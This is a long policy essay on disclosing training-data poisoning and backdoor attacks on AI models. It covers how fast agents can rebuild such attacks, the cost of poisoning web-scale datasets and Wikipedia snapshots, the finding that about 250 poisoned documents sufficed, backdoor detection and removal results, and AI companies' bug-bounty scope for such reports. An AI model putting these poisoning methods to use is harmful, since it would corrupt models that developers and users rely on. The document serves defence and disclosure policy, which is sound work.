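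PaperBench also tested doctoral students in machine learning, who tried to replicate some of the papers. On a subset of three papers, the students scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, keeping the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27 per cent. The agents did well at first and then made little further progress, whereas the students kept improving. The agents found it easier to write plausible code than to get an experiment to work. In a lighter version of the test, o1 scored 43 per cent when graded only on whether the code was right, and not on whether the experiments ran and gave the expected results.

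These scores are out of date. Agents now work on hard technical problems for much longer. GLM 5.3, for example, attacked Firefox for up to 48 hours, the same time that the students had. Mythos Preview solved ten times as many of Wang and colleagues' exploit tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. An author at the end of 2026 should expect a leading agent to write usable code for most attacks that a paper describes clearly. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a model can also write harmful training data.

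Replication scores would not directly measure how well agents can rebuild attacks, even if they were current. PaperBench tested whether agents could reproduce a paper's main results, which may involve several models, comparisons and datasets. An attacker's task is easier because it requires only one version that works. But the agents had notes from the original researchers clarifying ambiguous points in their papers, and someone rebuilding an attack is unlikely to get that help from an author who withheld the code.

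Missing details slow attackers most when many choices have to be right together. If a paper leaves out one setting, an agent can try a dozen values. If it leaves out six, with five plausible values each, there are 15,625 combinations. An experienced researcher or a good agent would try only a small fraction of them, but each trial still takes time and money. Papers often list every setting in an appendix so that other researchers can check the work, which leaves attackers little to guess.

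### Testing without the target

Agents are good at building exploits partly because a computer can check each attempt. For example, an attacker can install Firefox, run the exploit and have the agent try again if it fails. Nobody needs to understand why an attempt failed if the agent can keep trying until one works. In Wang and colleagues' test, an agent using GPT-5.5 called the model an average of 375 times per flaw in about 70 minutes.

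Someone poisoning a company's training data usually can't refine the attack by testing it repeatedly on the company's model. The company trains its model once, over weeks or months, on data that the attacker mostly hasn't seen and after filtering that the attacker can't inspect. The attacker may learn whether the poisoned examples worked only when the finished model goes on sale. If they didn't work, the attacker may not learn whether the filter removed them, the company never collected them, or later training undid their effect.

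Attackers can still practise on a small model of their own. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant as models grew, which makes such practice more useful than researchers once thought, at least for simple behaviour. But a small model doesn't reproduce the company's data, filters or later stages of training. Attacks are much easier for someone who alters a model and uploads it to a public hub, because they can test the exact file the victim will download.

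Withholding code causes only some of these difficulties. An attacker who downloads the published program still can't see the company's filter or speed up its training, so withholding the program adds only the work it would have saved. But the uncertainty makes tested code more valuable. An attacker who gets one try and can't see the result would rather use a program that several research groups have run successfully than an agent's reconstruction, which might contain a mistake that only shows on the real target.

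Repeating an experiment that pretrains large models from scratch may cost more than most attackers can pay, with or without the code. Released code still spares them the failed runs that the researchers went through first.

### The delay for a simple attack and for an intricate one

The time needed to rebuild a training attack is roughly

w + n × t ÷ k

where w is the time spent writing the code, n is the number of trial runs before the attack works, t is the length of each run, and k is the number of runs the attacker can afford at once. AI agents greatly reduce w. They may reduce n by choosing better experiments, but t depends mostly on hardware. The figures in the table are invented.

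| | Simple attack | Intricate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code by hand | 5 days | 40 days |
| Writing it with an agent | half a day | 4 days |
| Trial runs | 10 runs of 2 hours, one at a time | 200 runs of 24 hours, four at a time |
| Time spent on trials | under a day | 50 days |
| Total by hand | about 6 days | 90 days |
| Total with an agent | under a day and a half | 54 days |

The agent writes both programs about ten times as fast, but it cuts the total time for the intricate attack by only two-fifths because the trials take as long as before. If it also chose its trials well enough to need only 100, the total would fall to 29 days. An attacker who ran all 200 trials but could afford eight at once would also finish in 29 days. At $100 each, 200 trials would cost $20,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

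An attacker with the released code would still need some trials to adapt it. If 20 runs were enough, they would take 5 days, so withholding the code would add 49 days of delay rather than the full 54. For the simple attack, two runs with the released code would take 4 hours, so withholding it would add a little over a day.

AI also changes who benefits from a release. Someone who can install a program but can't write one may now need only the paper and an agent. Fewer people therefore need the released code, and more fall within Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone for the description itself. Withholding the code now delays such a person by about as long as their agent takes to write it, plus any wait for a model that will do the work.

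Withholding the code for a simple attack that a paper describes in full probably delays anyone with a capable agent by a few hours to a few days. For an intricate attack, the delay may be several weeks, or a few months if the paper also omits settings that are hard to guess. If only the most capable closed models can rebuild the attack and their safeguards hold, attackers who depend on downloadable models may have to wait another six or seven months. These estimates rely heavily on evidence from software, where agents can check their work far more easily, so they may be too short for attacks that take many long training runs to get right.

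## Whether a poisoned model or dataset can be fixed

The case for disclosing a software flaw depends heavily on whether a patch exists. In the earlier comparison of harm and benefit, a dependable patch means a high p, the chance that a defence exists and developers adopt it. Training attacks have no single equivalent of a patch, only a few partial substitutes.

| Measure | What it needs | Main cost | Who can apply it | What it leaves unsolved |
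|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking where data and models came from | Records of who made them | Staff time and fewer usable sources | Developers, hubs and anyone who downloads | A trusted source can pass on poison without knowing it |
| Fixing a dataset's contents with cryptographic hashes | A trusted first copy | Loss of files that changed innocently | Maintainers publish the hashes and downloaders check them | Poison in the first copy |
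| Filtering | The training data and some idea of what to look for | Computing and discarded good text | Whoever trains the model | Poison that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Searching a finished model | Usually the model's parameters | Computing and false alarms | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable | A clean result proves little |
| Further clean training | The parameters and clean data | Some computing and perhaps some lost ability | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable | No proof that the backdoor has gone |
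| Retraining | Clean data and the original training set-up | Up to the full cost of the original | Usually only the original developer | Old copies stay in use |

### Fixing the contents of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a weakness that does have something close to a patch. The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. The content at an address may have changed since the maintainer saw it, so whoever controls the website at the time of the download decides what goes into the training data.

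The team estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. In a test on the team's own copy, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60 per cent of the time. People were still downloading the ten datasets the team studied, with more than 800 downloads in six months, and an attacker could have poisoned any of them.

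The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloading program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. This stops an attacker who takes over a website after the maintainer has recorded the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested adding hashes. Six of the datasets now have them. This is a good response but a narrow one, because four of the six belong to the non-profit group LAION and the other two to Google, where five of the paper's nine authors worked. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the download requests they observed. The maintainers acted on a private report with a suggested fix, and the code that helped most was defensive, so none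 of this required the team to publish attack code.

A hash protects only people who check it. Two older face-image datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could check them.

Checking also shrinks the dataset. The team had the original images from a Google dataset of 3.3 million, downloaded in 2018, and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize, crop or re-encode images for ordinary reasons, so a strict check would have discarded about 60 per cent of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless.

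The image dataset COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release in August 2022, an outsider could already have taken control of 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000. Maintainers therefore need to record hashes as they collect the images, rather than waiting until they publish the list.

Wikipedia has a related weakness because many developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site quickly, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put altered text into 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a snapshot, although limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would leave about a fifth as much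 vandalism as a five-minute wait.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper's latest version, from May 2024, reports no change to the snapshots. At that point COYO-700M and the face dataset VGG Face still had no cryptographic hashes, and neither did three large datasets that other groups had released after the team's first warning. Some of these problems may have been fixed since.

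General crawls such as Common Crawl, which copies a large part of the public web, are a much larger gap in the defences because there is no trusted first copy to compare with and no editor to catch malicious changes. Carlini and colleagues mention the possibility of trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many separate websites, but leave the details to future work.

### Text that carries poison from the start

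Souly and colleagues studied this harder case, in which the poisoned text is already online when the developer collects it, so every hash would match. In their main experiment, they trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents. The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked in their tests was 250, which succeeded at every model size, while 100 failed.

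Poisoning through web documents can't be patched like an ordinary software bug. The web has no maintainer to notify, and the training program has no faulty line to correct because it is meant to learn from documents. The developer's best chance is to remove the poisoned documents before training.

In the largest runs, the 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. If the clean documents were of similar length, a developer would be looking for 250 documents among some 155 million. It helps that the developer can lose some good text in the search, since a filter that wrongly discarded one document in a hundred would hardly affect the model.

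The filter wouldn't have to find everything either. Since 100 documents were too few in these experiments, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have stopped the attack. If a filter removed nine-tenths of all poisoned text, an attacker would have to get about 2,500 documents into the crawl instead of 250. But these figures depend on the filter detecting a good share of the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test filters, and the gibberish in their poisoned documents is more conspicuous than most behaviour an attacker would want. They also leave open whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents.

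Filtering can cause social harm that the number of discarded documents doesn't measure. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier warnings, from research on image datasets, that filters tend to remove material about marginalised people.

Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect than a web crawl. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A developer could have people or other models read all 100,000 examples, but reading an entire web crawl this way would be a huge undertaking.

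### Searching a finished model

A company that builds on a downloaded model usually never sees the text the model was trained on, so it can only examine the model itself. In 2020 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to find out how well this works. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

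Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which was quick but worked less well as models grew. Others searched for an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour. This took far more computing and was arguably the most successful approach.

One of the programme's scores was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Results varied enormously with the kind of model:

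| Hidden test models | Detectors' scores |
|---|---|
| Agents acting in small simulated worlds (three rounds, 2023 and 2024) | 0.95 to 0.99, averaging the detectors that met the analysts' standard |
| Malware classifiers (August 2024) | 0.72, averaging five detectors, after the analysts had relaxed the standard |
| Language models that follow instructions (October 2024) | All below 0.6 |

In an earlier round with language models, in April 2024, four teams had perfect scores, but the round contained only 12 models. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 other backdoored models that didn't meet the round's entry rules, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to chance. Reese and colleagues warn that detectors easily become too closely fitted to one round's models. A high score on hidden models is therefore only partly reassuring when the same people made the practice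 models in the same way.

The programme did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents, so its results are weakest for the systems that companies now use most.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues had similar trouble with newer models. They planted backdoors in six downloadable models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover the triggers. They assumed that the defender had the parameters and knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, but didn't know which input would set it off. Their best method recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, and two other methods never recovered it. The team had made these backdoors itself and kept them simple, so the 42 per cent probably overstates how well the method works.

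It was easier to tell that something was wrong. Many of the poisoned models had also become more willing to answer harmful requests after unrelated inputs, and their scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to ten points. A developer who sees signs like these can reject a downloaded model without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a serious attacker would want a model that passes ordinary checks, which these crude ones might not.

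Microsoft is more optimistic. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that checks downloadable models for traces that poisoned training tends to leave. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, a poisoned model tends to memorise some of the examples that poisoned it, and the scanner extracts them and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner needs no extra training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

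Hughes and colleagues think nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, partly because ordinary models have countless harmless behaviours that look the same internally. For example, a request to answer in Spanish changes everything the model writes afterwards, just as a backdoor trigger does. The disagreement is over whether poisoned training always leaves recognisable traces. The best way to find out would be to test detection methods on models that their developers neither made nor saw beforehand, as in TrojAI.

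Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and that detectors mistake some of these for backdoors. These false alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 100,000 models on a hub have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would raise 5,085 alarms, of which fewer than 2 per cent would be real. If a report had narrowed the search to 1,000 models that included the same 100, the detector would raise 135 alarms, two-thirds of them real. Telling a hub's operators where to look may therefore help more than giving them a somewhat better detector.

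Knowing the trigger helps even more. For each backdoor in 40 language models, the TrojAI evaluators trained a simple classifier to recognise from the model's internal activity when the hidden behaviour was about to appear. The median score was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best layer of each model, and the method requires examples containing the trigger. A researcher who finds a backdoor in a company's model can supply those examples privately, provided the company accepts such reports.

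### Training the backdoor out

Models gradually lose some of what they have learned when they train on other data, so a developer might hope to remove a backdoor by continuing to train on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this with the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. They started from a copy saved halfway through the model's training, trained in the backdoor until it worked almost every time, and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

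The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed poisoned and clean text. The team compared only three mixtures, so it drew no general rule. The run lasted 1,700 steps, only about 1 per cent of a full Pythia training run, and a longer one might have weakened the backdoor further.

The experiment tested a mild behaviour, switching languages, and the team did not put its pretrained models through the realistic fine-tuning that a commercial model receives. Such fine-tuning might remove the backdoor or leave it intact. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings as inconclusive. One group found that a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. An Anthropic team led by Evan Hubinger found that larger models tended to keep their backdoors, but that team had planted them after pretraining.

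*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned a small Gemini model (1.8 billion parameters) to write code containing an attacker's chosen encryption key in response to a trigger. After further fine-tuning on clean programming examples, the model no longer produced any part of the key.

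This seems to contradict the finding by Hubinger's team that backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. The hidden behaviour was related to the clean data differently in the two studies, and their own test was stricter, counting an attack as successful only if the model reproduced an exact string. A backdoor that has to produce an exact string may be easier to break than one that only has to produce some harmful answer. It would be rash to expect the good result to carry over, because one side of the comparison used only one small model.

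All these researchers could measure how much a backdoor weakened because they had planted it and knew the trigger. A developer who only suspects a backdoor can run the same clean training but can't check whether it worked. The TrojAI teams also tried disabling parts of a model and training a fresh model to copy the suspect one. Some methods greatly reduced the backdoor's effect while keeping most of the model's ability. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be sure nothing is left.

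Retraining on clean data is the surest repair, but the developer has to know which data was bad. The amount of retraining depends on where the poison came in. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. If it was in the web text used for pretraining, the developer may have to start from scratch, then repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

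Retraining from scratch takes much more computing for larger models, because the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in their standard runs, so their 13-billion-parameter model took about 470 times as much computing to train as their 600-million-parameter model, although poisoning it took no more documents.

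A company that is about to train a new model may clean the data for that model and rely on weaker measures until the new model is ready. Customers would then keep using the poisoned model for months. Smaller firms that build on someone else's model usually can't clean the data and retrain, because they have neither the original data nor the money to train on it.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

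Even a complete repair doesn't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a warning and a clean version, and the model hub can remove the old file, but people can keep using the copies they have.

Many people also fine-tune a downloaded model and publish the result, which may carry the backdoor under a different name. A hub can use hashes to find exact copies of a bad file, but fine-tuned versions have different hashes, so somebody has to trace which models were derived from the bad one. Fixing a dataset also doesn't fix existing copies. Adding hashes to LAION-400M did not help people who had already downloaded the images, and an old Wikipedia snapshot keeps its vandalism after editors have corrected the article.

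Experience with software flaws suggests that warnings alone won't get most copies of a poisoned model or dataset replaced. Organisations don't fully fix most of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, even though those flaws generally have an official patch and are well publicised.

General attack code doesn't affect unpoisoned models that people already have, only models that somebody has yet to train or alter. But anyone who learns the trigger for a backdoor in a model already in circulation can use it against every remaining copy, possibly for years. The argument for sending such a trigger to the developer and the hub, and keeping it out of the public report, is therefore much stronger than the argument for withholding a general method.

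### Mitigations in place of patches

In March 2022, Lohn and Hoffman argued in *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that fixes for machine-learning systems often only partly remove a vulnerability, and are expensive or make the system work less well. They added that some vendors will be unable or unwilling to provide fixes at all. They therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches and inform not only vendors but also users and security managers, who will have to make more of the decisions.

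For a training attack, such a disclosure would explain which data sources or kinds of model are at risk and how to limit the damage a compromised model can do. For example, Lin and colleagues advise treating all language model output as untrusted and thinking carefully before running code a model has written. This works against undetected backdoors, but it takes up some of the time people hoped to save by using the model, and it relies on a reviewer noticing what is wrong with the code. An author can give such advice in a written description without releasing attack code.

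The usual reply is that people build mitigations by studying attacks. Microsoft cites the published finding by Hubinger's team that safety training failed to remove its backdoors as a reason for developing new defences. The TrojAI teams needed many poisoned models, and single rounds used as many as 462 clean and poisoned models. Souly and colleagues, who withheld their code and data, also hoped their findings would lead to better defences.

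CSET partly takes this side too, since it asked for disclosures to include more proof-of-concept exploits. A company can often tell whether a software flaw affects it without running an exploit, for instance by looking up a version number. Machine-learning systems differ more from one user to the next, so a company may have to try the attack to find out. CSET also thought that such exploits were of little practical use to attackers because they were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. This argument is less convincing for data poisoning because Souly and colleagues made the same attack work across model sizes and repeated training runs, although they did not attack a real company's pipeline.

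Defenders need attack materials, but those materials may not need to be public. In TrojAI, teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on test models the teams never received and returned the scores. A trusted institution could therefore test a defence without handing out the attack. The programme did publish other poisoned models for practice, along with a leaderboard, to attract outside researchers. Some used the datasets to develop new methods, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme engaged the wider research community less than they had hoped.

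## How AI companies treat reports of training attacks

A researcher who withholds attack code from the public can still share it privately with people who might build a defence, if they will accept it. Many AI companies have copied the software industry's arrangements for receiving reports of flaws. These arrangements suit flaws in a particular product, and very few of the companies mention training attacks.

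### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories that include model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt (a standard website file for publishing security contacts), on platforms that host reward programmes, and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

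Researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 AI companies, or 36 per cent of those they examined. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. About 16 per cent published rules for reporting but paid nothing, and the other 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. Just 8 per cent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, which customers use to prepare data and train models.

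Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 pieces and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers separately sorted the same 100 pieces. Their agreement scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

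| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in material the model reads (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Requests that get round a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

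Piao and colleagues found seven mentions of data poisoning across 264 companies, so at most seven companies had taken any position on it. They count it among the flaws that companies consistently accept because the acceptance rate in those mentions was 86 per cent. A researcher who reports data poisoning will seldom be refused, but will much more often find that the company's policy does not cover the case.

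Companies may still consider such a report. The study classed 115 companies as silent, meaning they accepted reports but said nothing about AI flaws. One of them, the coding-tool company Cursor, has nevertheless patched a flaw that let attackers run code through its AI agent.

The team also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies, taken from a public database of AI failures, and with 260 papers from four leading security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and failures of safety or capability made up about half of the incidents. More than half of the papers dealt with technical attacks such as poisoning, model extraction and inputs altered to cause errors. The policies were closer in subject to the papers than to the incidents, but they lagged behind the research. For example, academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first companies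 to accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023.

This comparison is weak evidence that poisoning worries researchers more than the public, because the incident database relies heavily on press reports and journalists can't see a working backdoor. Piao and colleagues make a similar point about technical attacks in general, which companies may fix quietly.

For an author deciding whom to tell, the study's more important limit is that it covers only what companies had published by August 2025, which may not match how they handle reports. A company with a generous policy may leave reports unread, and others may run private programmes or handle reports well without advertising it.

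### Why a training attack fits the process badly

An ordinary vulnerability report names a product and a version. The vendor reproduces the attack, writes a patch and releases it under a new version number, so users can check whether they are still vulnerable. Each of these steps can be harder for a training attack.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that most attacks on AI systems don't depend on a particular model. A poisoning method that works at several model sizes is a potential problem for everyone who trains on web text, including companies whose models the researcher has never tested. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that AI security reports should mostly record which weaknesses attackers are using, because developers can already assume that their models have those weaknesses. This conclusion undervalues new research such as Souly and colleagues'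 experiments, which made a known weakness look much easier to exploit.

The CVE List of known software flaws is poorly suited to recording attacks on model training. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) considered what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE identifiers, the numbers given to entries on the list. Three years later, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) found only two such identifiers. They also note that people who use a model over the internet usually can't see which version they have. After the company changes the model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem, so they can't easily tell whether the company fixed it or it disappeared by coincidence.

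Researchers also can't properly demonstrate data poisoning on the real system without risking harm to the company's customers. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI promise some legal protection to researchers acting in good faith, but such a demonstration would itself be an attack. If researchers test only their own models, the company can answer that its filters would have caught the poison, and only the company can check whether that's true.

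Eight companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded reports about AI systems that showed too little security impact, and five excluded behaviour that the reporter could not reproduce reliably. These rules spare staff from reviewing every odd chatbot answer, but if applied strictly, they would also exclude most research on data poisoning.

A researcher who finds a suspicious behaviour in a company's finished model has difficulty showing where it came from. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the cause could be polluted data, a reused model or altered code, and even finding a malicious example in the training data may not prove that it caused the behaviour. Inside the company, the security team and the machine-learning team may each think the other should deal with the problem.

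### Who could act on a report

A useful report explains what the attacker must control, which stage of training the attack affects, which models and defences the researchers tested, and how often the attack worked. None of this requires code, although a recipient may want code to test a filter or detector. The best recipient depends on what the researcher has found.

| Recipient | Details it especially needs | What it can do | Main limit |
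|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The amount of poison needed and the signs it leaves | Search its training data, add filters, test or retrain its models | Protects only its own models |
| Dataset maintainer | The affected files or the weak step in collecting them | Remove files, add hashes, warn users | Can't recall copies |
| Model hub | The exact file and, if known, the trigger | Remove the file, look for copies, warn people who downloaded it | Altered copies are hard to trace |
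| National body or coordination centre | The method and the developers likely to be affected | Alert many developers together and publish advice | Can't repair anyone's model |

The image-dataset maintainers who added hashes after Carlini and colleagues' private report could do so because they controlled the datasets. Nobody has that control when a poisoning method works on any web crawl, so researchers should report it to several developers and preferably to a coordination centre as well. Companies that build products on somebody else's model may be the first to receive reports of problems they can't fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies forward such reports to the model's developer, or disclose which models they use so that researchers can contact the developer directly.

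Reporting forms often omit details the recipients want. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers they needed to know a model's exact version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left a blank box for the rest. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the reporter had disclosed the flaw publicly or was about to, which recipients need to know to judge how urgent the report is.

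### What the main programmes pay for

Google is one of the few companies to have named training attacks in its rules. The criteria it published in October 2023 covered backdoors in its models and manipulation of their training data, but only where the model's output was used to change a victim's account or data. A backdoor that makes a chatbot produce gibberish or answer a dangerous question would not qualify. A backdoor in a model that manages somebody's email might qualify if it could make the model delete messages.

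Google moved AI bug reports into a separate programme in October 2025. The programme pays up to $20,000 for a flaw in an important product, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. It still covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information. SecurityWeek reported that it excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems.

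Microsoft's guide to sorting AI security reports lists data poisoning as a threat, and the company's published severity ratings put attacks made through single requests in a separate category. A researcher with a training attack therefore has a better idea of how Microsoft would classify it than of how most other companies would.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent into leaking a user's information. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. The program doesn't list training attacks, but OpenAI may accept unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the reporter can propose "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A paper showing that poisoning works would probably not meet the remediation requirement, but one that included a tested filter might.

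OpenAI pays much more for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards. Since July 2026 it has offered $50,000 for one that works across its whole set of test questions, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has a similar programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, and participants may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like others to copy this model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

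Researchers with a training attack to report seem more likely to find that a bounty programme doesn't cover it than that the programme pays poorly. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, of which 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### The companies' reasons for a narrow scope

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features". Google may want to keep the feature and limit how far people can misuse it. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with model security are a poor fit for a bounty program because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

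Both companies used the argument mainly to defend excluding jailbreaks and bad answers, but it also applies quite well to a general poisoning method, which no patch can remove. It is much weaker for a specific backdoor in one model, because nobody wants that backdoor as a feature and the company can at least withdraw the model.

Companies also have limited time to check reports. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said the growing number of reports, many describing flaws found with AI, was straining every stage from checking to repair. Confirming a claim about poisoning might take a company weeks and a costly training run. This is a good reason not to pay for every such report, but companies can still provide an address for these reports and have someone read them.

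### Confidentiality and unanswered reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accuse AI companies of grading jailbreak reports by secret standards, silencing the people who submit them and promising nothing in return. They draw largely on their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. Despite those contacts, Gleave finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for responding.

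This account comes from two people with a stake in how outside testing is organised, and it can't establish how often companies ignore reports. An earlier case supports the same conclusion and is closer to a training attack because it involved many companies at once. Piao and colleagues write that Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson received little response when they reported a weakness shared by several commercial language systems, and that most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

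Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the companies' silence, since a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the danger. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report.

Confidentiality terms could prevent a researcher who reports a poisoning method to one developer from warning others or publishing a description. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Researchers do not currently have to report training attacks through either programme, but they should read any programme's terms before submitting an attack.

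The companies have a fair reason for some secrecy, because a jailbreak that leaks before it is fixed can help people build weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a description-only release with a waiting period. Agreements would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is ready or an agreed period has passed. In the meantime, researchers could inform governments and other affected developers.

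Government bodies have been more favourable to the existing programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that staff of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute wrote in September 2025 that bounties for bypassing safeguards could be useful in the way vulnerability disclosure has been for software.

### Plans for a shared reporting system

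Cattell and colleagues proposed a process for reporting flaws in AI models without having to prove a security vulnerability. A developer would publish what a model is for and what it should and shouldn't do, and anything unexpected outside those limits would count as a flaw. An automated system would help reproduce the flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The organisers of a public testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON then tried the process, with a panel judging contested reports.

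This would work well for a backdoor in a finished model, because no developer would list responding secretly to a trigger among its model's purposes. It would be less useful for a general training attack, which isn't the behaviour of any one model.

Longpre, Cattell's co-author Ghosh and others then proposed a wider scheme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The paper grew out of a workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants wanted standard reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could send organisations the reports that carry labels they subscribe to. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled with the name of one of its Llama models. A label such as "trained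 on web text" could be used to route reports of a poisoning method, though those reports would have to go to nearly every developer.

Bieringer and colleagues also want an independent body to oversee reports. They suggest that organisations pool harmful inputs and other attack data and release them in batches, which would spread the cost and give developers time to prepare. A batch of poisoned training examples would be useful for testing filters, but somebody would have to decide who may have it.

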